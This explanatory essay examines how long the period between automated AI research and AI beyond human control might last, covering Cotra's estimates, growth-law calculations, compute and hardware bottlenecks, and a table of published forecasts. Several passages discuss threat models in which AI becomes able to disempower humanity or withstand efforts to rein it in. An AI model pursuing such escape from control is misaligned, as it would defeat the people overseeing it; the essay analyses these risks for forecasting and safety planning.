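# How long the window of AI-driven acceleration may last, and whether AI-assisted defence can be ready in time

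## What is the window, and what opens and closes it?

Much of the work of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems is research and programming, and AI now does a growing share of it. That share is called the automation of AI research, and automation is full when the work no longer needs people. Some forecasters expect full or nearly full automation to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. The endpoint is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

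The window, a related period with a more practical definition, opens when AI automates most AI research. It closes when AI becomes too powerful for people to control, or when change becomes too fast for them to manage. In between, people would have early transformative AI that could do much of the work of researchers and engineers but was not yet beyond human control. They could use it to work on protection against the systems that come next.

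### Cotra's one, two or six years

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, an organisation whose podcast covers large-scale risks, that there might be a 12-month, two-year or six-year window "before everything goes totally crazy". She gave the interview in October 2025, when she was a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). By the time it came out in February 2026, she had joined METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do.

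The figures come from an argument about older technologies. Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. Computers made hacking possible, but also automated monitoring for intrusions and automated searches for vulnerable code. Part of Cotra's point is that people can picture a new technology's harms in detail but have much more trouble picturing the responses it would allow. Using AI to counter the dangers of AI is therefore less circular than it sounds.

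She thinks societies will have less time to adapt to AI than to earlier technologies. Cars did not speed up every other technology at once, and societies had decades to adapt to them. AI that automates AI research might compress the AI progress that people expected over the next 10, 20 or 30 years into a year or two, or even six months. She hopes early systems will help people control the next generation and align it (give it motives that make it honest and steerable), and that each generation will help do the same for the one after it. She calls herself "fairly optimistic" about this, but says 12 months is not enough time to get everything in order.

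Cotra attached no probabilities to the three figures and did not say what would separate a one-year world from a six-year one. Elsewhere in the conversation she treated about 12 months as the default, and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned only "perhaps a year or less" in the summary he published with the episode. Her written forecasts for 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also suggest a short window. She gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI better than the world's leading expert in every domain would exist by then, mainly because automation in mid-2026 might lead to a rapid explosion. Together, these forecasts imply that if automation came in 2026, she thought AI better than the top experts was about as likely as not to follow within months.

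The end point also shifts during the interview. "Everything goes totally crazy" describes the pace of change in the world, while Cotra's 12-month default refers to a superintelligence that could easily take over. Those events might be years apart, so it matters which one a forecaster means.

### What opens it

People use the term "AGI", artificial general intelligence, too loosely for its arrival to mark the start of the window. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight of the ten also said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them on the tension, they fell back on a much milder meaning of the word. OpenAI's own definition, which Cotra quotes in Planned Obsolescence, is "highly autonomous systems that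 outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, already met this definition, but Cotra disagreed. A takeoff measured from a weak form of AGI will be long simply because the measurement starts early.

The classic measure of takeoff, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. All three of Cotra's figures are moderate on that scale. Usage has since changed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted months as fast and years as slow. In a recent text, "slow takeoff" probably means a few years.

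Bostrom also defined "crossover", the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others. The reading guide uses an example to show how far an ordinary useful tool falls short of this. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google saves 0.05% of its staff time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. The guide finds Bostrom's case for a quick passage unconvincing, and considers its most controversial step to be the assumption that crossover would be near, or growth already explosive, once AI reached human level.

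Cotra has since proposed tests for how close AI research is to running on its own. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence she asks what would happen to progress in a field if all the people left. In farming, output would fall by 100%, however good the tractors, because tractors do not drive themselves out to the fields and decide what to plant. (Taking away the machines would also cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.) From this she derives a scale with three thresholds:

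- **Adequacy**: without people, the machines still make some progress, however slowly.
- **Parity**: losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy**: progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold a computer back.

Her working definition of full automation of AI research sits a little beyond parity. Under it, the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a cut-off she calls "pretty arbitrary". She thought adequacy was very close and perhaps already past, with parity another couple of years after it and supremacy within a year of parity, or about three years after adequacy. The tests are also hard to run. No company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely manage it, so adequacy might pass unnoticed.

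Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, starts measuring even earlier, from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years. He counts what AI could do so that slow adoption by businesses doesn't affect the measurement. The period is longer when he counts only tasks within AI research, mostly because he expects AI to reach 20% sooner there than elsewhere.

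### What closes it

Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two possible end points: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. If AI reached the first point in 2031, the second might still take many years, because people would need to build robots and factories and change regulations and habits.

Loss of control would end the window in a different way. In her 2026 forecasts, Cotra defines its unrecoverable form as a population of AI systems that answers to no person or organisation and could withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to destroy it or rein it in. In the interview, she has an earlier closing point in mind, when AI becomes able to cause this, whether or not it does. This earlier point is more useful for planning defences, because from then on safety depends on what the AI chooses to do.

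The window could also be defined as lasting until AI no longer needs people at all. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate "self-sufficient AI", systems that could keep themselves running and growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If it never does, a window with this end point would never close.

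Cotra's more recent yardstick measures a rate of progress instead of a single end point. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, she takes the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over the last 20 years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI takes over all their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring. On a fast-takeoff view, the answer stays near one for months while AI improves itself in software, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or days. On a slow-takeoff view, AI's self-improvement accelerates only as AI and robots take over chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain, so people see changes in the physical world earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within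 years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, with AI either speeding up research modestly or only keeping growth from slowing.

This yardstick helps expose disagreements that the word "AGI" hides, since two people can agree on a date for AGI and differ a hundredfold on what happens next. It works less well as an alarm, because if the fast view is right, someone watching batteries and spacecraft would see almost nothing until the window had closed.

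The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the window by AI capability rather than dates. In his "sweet spot", AI is capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle AI safely, but has no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. How long the sweet spot lasts depends on how fast AI moves through it. People can widen it with stronger precautions, which raise the level of capability at which AI becomes uncontrollable. Carlsmith also says different tasks may have different sweet spots. For instance, AI might be good enough to help governments negotiate before it is good enough to do alignment research.

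### One invented timeline, measured six ways

Suppose events went as follows. All the dates are made up.

- January 2028: AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.
- July 2029: AI research passes Cotra's 25% test for full automation.
- October 2029: AI becomes good enough to transform defensive work.
- January 2030: AI could do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.
- July 2030: AI could overpower humanity despite the precautions in place.
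- January 2031: superintelligence exists.
- July 2033: physical technology advances ten old-style years per calendar year.
- January 2036: AI does almost all economically productive work.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI useful for defence | AI beyond control | 9 months |
| AI research automated | AI beyond control | 1 year |
| Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 1 year |
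| 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 2 years |
| AI research automated | Tenfold pace in physical technology | 4 years |
| Human-level AI | AI does almost all productive work | 6 years |

One forecaster could say the window lasts nine months and another six years, even if they agreed on every date in the list. Some of the lengths also depend on a chosen threshold. If we counted automated research as starting at parity, in January 2029 for example, the one-year window up to loss of control would become 18 months.

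The nine-month row is the most relevant to defence and the one people can most directly change. If better security and monitoring added six months before AI could overpower humanity, the usable time would grow from nine months to 15, without any slowing of AI progress. The rows that end with changes in the physical world matter more for laws and institutions, which have to cope with the new technology even if AI stays under control.

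### When the window would be usable

Cotra's plan requires a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollably powerful. People must be able to notice that this period is approaching, and it must last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown in AI development. If AI crossed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, she says, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late.

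One can expect the window to last at least some months, and perhaps not many more, without assuming a sudden jump in capability. Cotra and Piper argued in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that if those AIs did AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Carlsmith doubts whether humanity will get to use a sweet spot. There might never be one, because AI might become able to disempower humanity by the time it can help much. The sweet spot might also pass too quickly to matter, or people might fail to get useful work out of AI that has the needed abilities. Some people, including (as Carlsmith understands them) the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers, perhaps cognitively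 enhanced, have made radical progress on alignment. If they are right, the window is of little use for planning.

The order in which AI gains abilities matters as much as the speed. Cotra's hardest case is AI that is superb at AI research and nothing else, not even the closely related safety research. Perhaps all it can do is make the next generation learn from less data. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system isn't very dangerous in itself, since it couldn't take over or invent weapons. Cotra compared such systems to AlphaFold, which is brilliant at predicting how proteins fold but has no broader awareness. She replied that the danger comes at the last step, when narrow systems might hit, almost blindly, on a design that becomes generally superintelligent very quickly. People could know for six months or a year that the explosion was under way and have no AI that could help them prepare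 for it.

Wiblin raised another risk, that a specialised model could design new pathogens before any model understands biology, medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures. AI might also be much better at making plans than at carrying them out. Cotra thinks training encourages this, because a person can read and approve a white paper in minutes, but finding out whether an AI is good at running a year-long project with thousands of people and robots takes far longer.

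AI's abilities are already uneven across kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the tasks AI completes half the time are about 20 times longer for a class of easily checked software work than for METR's standard set of tasks. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the post estimates that AI manages shorter tasks than on METR's set. Much of AI research is software engineering, so this looks a little like the ordering Cotra worries about. But a good deal of safety research is also software engineering, and she says the people she knows who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She expects AI to be at a greater disadvantage in work further from programming, such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design.

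Cotra also thinks a bad ordering could be fixed during the window. In most cases, AI that is good at AI research could work on the missing skills, so that people have a system good at biodefence or moral philosophy when they need one. This would use up part of the window, and it would not work with the narrowest systems she describes, which can only improve their successors' learning methods.

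## What determines how long it lasts?

AI systems improve mainly because developers give them more computing power ("compute") and researchers improve the software, which includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. New chips and data centres take years to arrive, but a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately. If the window turns out to be short, software will probably be the reason. In the software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, without needing new chips.

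Better AI adds research labour, which speeds up the loop. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so progress slows as the remaining ones take more work. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the balance between these effects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

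### The growth law

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. The law is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises this rate, and better software lowers it because fewer easy ideas are left.

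While people do the research, E grows only if companies hire more of them. If λ and β are both 1, software that is twice as good needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has likewise taken more and more researchers.

Full automation ties labour to software. When software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the improvement goes into capability instead, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds to labour in the same proportion, which they admit is questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the law becomes:

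dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

Here c is a constant, and the percentage growth rate is c × A^ε. If ε (epsilon) is positive, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate, so the next doubling comes sooner. If ε is zero, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the feedback loop dies out.

Researchers usually quote the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above zero. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 1.4, doubling the effort makes software 2.6 times better, which under full automation provides 2.6 times the labour, so the next doubling of effort comes sooner. With r = 0.7, doubling the effort provides only 1.6 times the labour, and the next doubling comes later.

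### From the law to a date

Call the growth rate g. A 1% improvement in A raises g by ε per cent, and A itself improves at the rate g, so g rises at a speed of ε × g². It follows that 1/g falls in a straight line, by ε every year, until it reaches zero and growth becomes infinite. The time this takes is:

T* = 1 / (ε × starting growth rate)

Because the line is straight, the pace of progress has doubled halfway to T* and is ten times the starting pace at nine-tenths of T*.

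The formula needs a starting growth rate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency, meaning that it needs half the compute for the same performance. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition and every four to six months for translation. For language models, the research group Epoch AI put the doubling time at about eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running language models of equal quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency.

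Suppose, a little more cautiously, that software improves threefold a year. The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. With ε = 0.39, which is the value Chan and colleagues use, T* is 1/(0.39 × 1.10), or about 2.3 years. If automation began by multiplying the pace by 2.3, because a large AI workforce had suddenly joined the human one, T* would be about one year. With ε = 0.15 and no initial boost, it would be about six years. (These lengths are close to Cotra's one, two and six years, but she did not derive her figures this way.)

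| ε | Pace at the start | T* | Pace reaches ten times the old rate | Software is 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Threefold a year | 2.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.39 | 2.3 times as fast as that | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.15 | Threefold a year | 6.1 years | 5.5 years | 3.0 years |

The last column matters because the window closes when AI reaches some level of capability, not at T*, and nobody knows how much better the software would have to be. If a hundredfold improvement is enough, the six-year case shrinks to three years. If a tenfold improvement is enough and software starts out improving threefold a year, the window lasts 1.4 years with ε = 0.39, 1.8 years with ε = 0.15, and only 2.1 years with no acceleration. So if the danger is close, the starting pace matters much more than ε, although most of the debate is about ε and r.

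For the same reason, a loop that fizzles could still produce a short window. Suppose ε is −0.2, but full automation first makes research ten times faster. The pace then falls steadily and takes about four years to return to its old level. In the first year, software would still improve by more than it would have in five years at the old pace.

### What the infinity means

The equation gives infinitely good software at T*. This is impossible, so T* is the time by which the model must have failed, not a forecast. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same family, with ε equal to 1, to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions this a month before that date and notes that the world's population is still finite.

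A growth curve can be accurate for a time even if its endpoint is absurd. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares such a curve to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process that later levels off. The accelerating curve might hold for only a year or two, but AI capability could still grow enormously in that time. T* is therefore best read as a rough scale for how quickly progress accelerates.

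### The calculation of September 2026

Chan and colleagues take λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r in these subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39.

With that ε, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues give the first doubling 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of progress in training efficiency, and add up nine doublings to be safe:

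4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, then, progress would be ten times as fast as now, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. The year and a half is counted from full automation, not from today, so this is not a forecast for early 2028.

Li and colleagues put the same inputs into the continuous version of the law and get a T* that depends on what "doubling in 4.5 months" means. If it describes the initial growth rate, T* is 16.65 months, and the first doubling takes 3.94 months because growth speeds up along the way. If it describes the time the first doubling takes, T* is 19.00 months. They don't offer either figure as a forecast.

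The calculation by Chan and colleagues is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that AI at OpenAI alone could do the work of 20 million. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 of them on a research task that would fill a person's working day. Allowing for a tenfold error in each direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

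We cannot use the law to predict how big a jump this would cause. If a company went from 5,000 researchers to the equivalent of 2 million, a λ of 1.40, taken literally, would make progress more than 4,000 times faster, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that they may not hold for very large amounts of labour.

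### How good is the evidence that r is above 1?

Eth and Davidson argue that r is above 1 if software doubles in efficiency every six months while the number of researchers takes longer than that to double. They judge that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Both also co-wrote the September 2026 paper, so its similar conclusion is not independent support.

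The estimates behind the average are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1. Even the differences between the central estimates change T* a lot. If β stays at 1.01 and software initially grows threefold a year, T* is four and a half years with an r of 1.2 and one year with an r of 1.9.

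The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind the law, as Ord sets it out, since extra researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimates may be too high because compute grew over the same years, and improvements that came from having more chips were attributed to researchers. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be slightly negative and the loop would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and β were also lower, so that r stayed the same, ε would be 0.28, and T* in the basic example would lengthen from 2.3 years to 3.3.

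Chan and colleagues accept that growing compute probably biases estimates of r upward. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but rather small gains otherwise. Past software progress may have depended on rising compute in this way, in which case progress would slow if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates of r leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and these can be large. The model also represents capability only as a number of researchers, though many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could bias r either way.

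A more basic problem is that it is unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently the systems run. Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. On present evidence, r seems somewhat more likely than not to be above 1 under full automation, but it could plausibly be well below 1.

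### Would experiments run out of compute?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with millions of AI researchers but the same data centres as before might produce ideas faster than it could test them.

Software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson think that this and other workarounds might let the loop keep accelerating. But this helps only if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose a company can run ten large tests a year, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. It could now run twenty tests of the old size. But the same improvement lets it train models that are twice as large in effective terms. If a test has to be half as big as the models it informs, the tests must double in size too, and the company can still run only ten a year.

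Whether the loop accelerates can depend on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Suppose the growth law is changed so that research effort is the geometric average of labour and experiments, and the 1.40 describes the returns to both together. If experiments can stay small, doubling software quality doubles the number of researchers and the number of experiments, and ε remains 0.39. If experiments must grow with the largest models, their number stays fixed, so doubling the workforce raises research effort by a factor of only 1.4. That lowers ε to 0.5 × 1.40 − 1.01, or −0.31, and the loop fizzles. For it to accelerate in this case, labour would have to account for at least 72% of research effort.

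According to Chan and colleagues' account of a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they do. One reason to think so is that a small test would have understated the value of the transformer. On the other hand, researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and many AI systems could work on predicting more of them. These systems might also look for approaches that use less compute, or for improvements that need no experiments.

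This seems to be the most important open question about the software loop, and companies could help answer it. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AIs that do research.

### Tasks that stay with people, and data that runs short

If people still had to do 10% of the research at their old speed, research overall could never go more than ten times faster, however fast AI did the rest. At 5%, the limit would be twenty times. The tasks left to people might include deciding which results to trust, or negotiating for electricity. The law above assumes full automation, so it leaves these tasks out.

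The reply is that the limit keeps rising if AI keeps taking over tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists showed that fast enough automation could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But their result assumes that AI automates hardware research as well as software research. It also doesn't establish how fast automation will be, and no one has good data on which tasks will resist it. The objection is therefore more a reason to expect a longer window than to expect no explosion. The extra time would be useful because AI would already be doing most of the research while people were still slowing the rest.

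A shortage of training data could also slow AI progress, but more in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. A data shortage might therefore slow the loop very little while slowing AI's progress in medicine much more, which would produce the bad ordering of abilities that Cotra worries about.

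### How long one trip round the loop takes

In the growth law, software improves continuously and every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better. In practice, someone has to train a new model first, and the longest training runs now take three months or more.

In the 17-month calculation, the first three doublings of software quality take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. From the third onward, each doubling takes less time than a training run of today's length. This is a problem for the calculation because, although a new model could be several doublings better than the last one, the old model would be doing the research until the new one was ready.

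Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it. If the generation time is fixed, growth can never become infinite by any finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a finite number of generations fit into the time, and each adds a finite amount. For a true blow-up, two things have to hold:

- **The generation times must add up to a finite total.** Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into two units of time. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit.
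- **The improvements must add up without limit.** They can be small, and they can even get smaller from one generation to the next, provided they don't shrink too quickly.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improvements to the main training run take months.

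His conclusion makes less difference to the window than one might expect. Li and colleagues also find that any fixed delay prevents a blow-up, but growth in their model is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r in each delay period. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, that total would grow about 3.7-fold every year. Even without a blow-up, people would have very little time to react.

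Companies might shorten the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. If training becomes twice as efficient, though, a company can produce an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't fully do both. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

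Ord finds it quite plausible that software will keep improving exponentially at a human pace until AI takes over more of the research, which would cut the generation time and raise the growth rate. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and later level off. In this scenario, the length of the window depends heavily on how short a generation can get. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade's progress every year and many of the same dangers.

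### How much room is left for improvement

Eventually r must fall below 1, because physics limits what any computer can do. Progress might reach other limits much sooner. Ord lists several, including the limits of neural networks as a type of algorithm, of silicon chips, and of what anyone can learn from the available data. An explosion could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

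Such a ceiling lengthens the window only if it is low. With ε = 0.39, progress is ten times as fast as at the start once software is about 370 times better. That improvement equals less than five and a half years of progress at threefold a year, which doesn't seem outlandish. With ε = 0.15, software would have to be nearly five million times better for the same speed-up, and it would be much more likely to hit a ceiling first. If r is only slightly above 1, then, the loop may reach the ceiling before it has sped up very much.

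Nobody knows how much further software can improve. The price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this to software. Gains this rapid suggest that software has not been close to a limit, but they don't show how far away the limit is. The limit on efficiency may also differ from the limit on intelligence.

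### The slower loops through chips, factories and robots

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on, which creates two further feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the other, AI and robots build and operate chip factories, along with the machinery and power supply those factories need.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a hardware loop, which Ord retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the work of doubling it. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole endless series of doublings would take four years. In reality, each doubling of computing speed has taken more researchers and more capital than the last, and factories need a minimum time to produce a new generation of chips.

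Designing better chips for existing factories is the quicker of the two hardware loops, and AI already helps with it. But the chips still have to be manufactured and installed in data centres, so a better design takes much longer to have an effect than a software improvement does. Changing the manufacturing process takes even longer. Ord gives a timescale of decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips. AI might shorten that a great deal, but it would still have to build and test physical machines.

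Factories and robots are slower still because they have to produce more of themselves. If a set of robots and factories took a year to build a second set, the supply of chips would at first double once a year. Software efficiency already doubles about every four to eight months, with people doing much of the research. The physical loop could speed up as the robots improved, as the slow-takeoff view in Cotra's writing describes.

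The hardware loops can still make progress accelerate when software improvements alone would not. The size of the AI workforce is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so more chips mean more AI researchers. Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 1.01. With a fixed stock of chips, ε is 0.9 − 1.01, or −0.11, and progress slows. If every doubling of software quality also eventually led to a quarter of a doubling in compute, ε would be 1.25 × 0.9 − 1.01, or about +0.12, and progress would accelerate.

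A shortage of compute for experiments may only postpone an explosion until AI can help supply more chips. Eth and Davidson's analysis holds hardware constant to see what software can do alone. Since hardware will keep improving, they think an intelligence explosion may be more likely than their analysis implies. The delay could still be very valuable to people trying to prepare, because the pace would depend on building factories, which takes years, rather than on software progress, which takes months.

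## How long do forecasters expect it to last?

Published estimates of the window's length range from a few months to decades. Much of that spread comes from forecasters measuring different intervals, so the table below lists the start and end points each one uses.

The earliest estimates here are Davidson's, from the model he built for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the basis for the scenario's pace in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). Eight months later they released a rebuilt model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland gave newer figures on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), which he recorded some months before its release in August 2026.

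Other forecasters estimate how much progress would fit into a given time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives such estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave his guesses to 80,000 Hours in February 2025. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued the same year that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade.

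In the table, an automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. A superhuman coder, the higher milestone, matches the company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher.

| Forecaster | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 3 years | 25% under 1 year, 80% under 10 | Growth model and judgement |
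| Davidson | 2023 | AI could do 20% of AI research | All AI research | 3 to 10 years | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 | Same |
| Davidson | 2023 | All cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | None given | Same |
| Greenblatt | February 2025 | AI research automated | Software 100,000 to 1,000,000 times better | 1 year | At his 25th percentile, progress barely speeds up | Judgement |
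| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 80% range: 3 months to over 70 years | Milestones and speed-up factors |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | AI research automated | Three years' progress at the old pace | Under 1 year | 20% chance of ten years' progress in under 1 year | Growth law, simulated |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | AI research labour rivals people's | A century of technological progress | Under 10 years | – | Growth in research effort |
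| Cotra | October 2025 | AI research automated | AI that could easily take over | About 1 year | Also mentions 2 and 6 years | Argument |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 to 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Simulation, then judgement |
| Lifland, AXRP | 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 20% chance of more than about 10 years | Same |
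| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI research automated | Ten times today's pace | 17 months | None given | Growth law |

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all estimate the length of roughly the same period, from AI that can do most of a company's programming or research to superintelligence. Their central estimates are between one and two years. Davidson's three-year estimate covers a period that starts much earlier and ends before superintelligence. The century of technological progress takes longest partly because people or robots have to build and test things.

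Even small differences in the starting point change the forecast. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. If the starting point is instead a superhuman coder, which arrives later, the chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027* (also about a year) is 38%.

### Why the dates can't simply be subtracted

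Surveys and forecasting platforms mostly collect forecasts of when AI will reach some level, not how long it will take to get from one level to another. Subtracting one median date from another can badly overstate the interval. Lifland told AXRP that his median date was about 2032 for an automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence. Those dates are four years apart, but his median for the interval is two years.

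Suppose, for example, that an automated coder arrives in 2030, 2032 or 2036, with equal odds, and superintelligence follows one, two or six years later, also with equal odds. The median wait is two years, but the median date for superintelligence across the nine combinations is 2036, four years after the median date for the coder. Both distributions have long tails on the late side, which makes the median date for superintelligence later than the coder's median date plus the median wait.

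Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. According to AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could automate every occupation. The two descriptions sound almost equivalent, but the answers are 69 years apart, a gap large enough to obscure a takeoff of one or two years.

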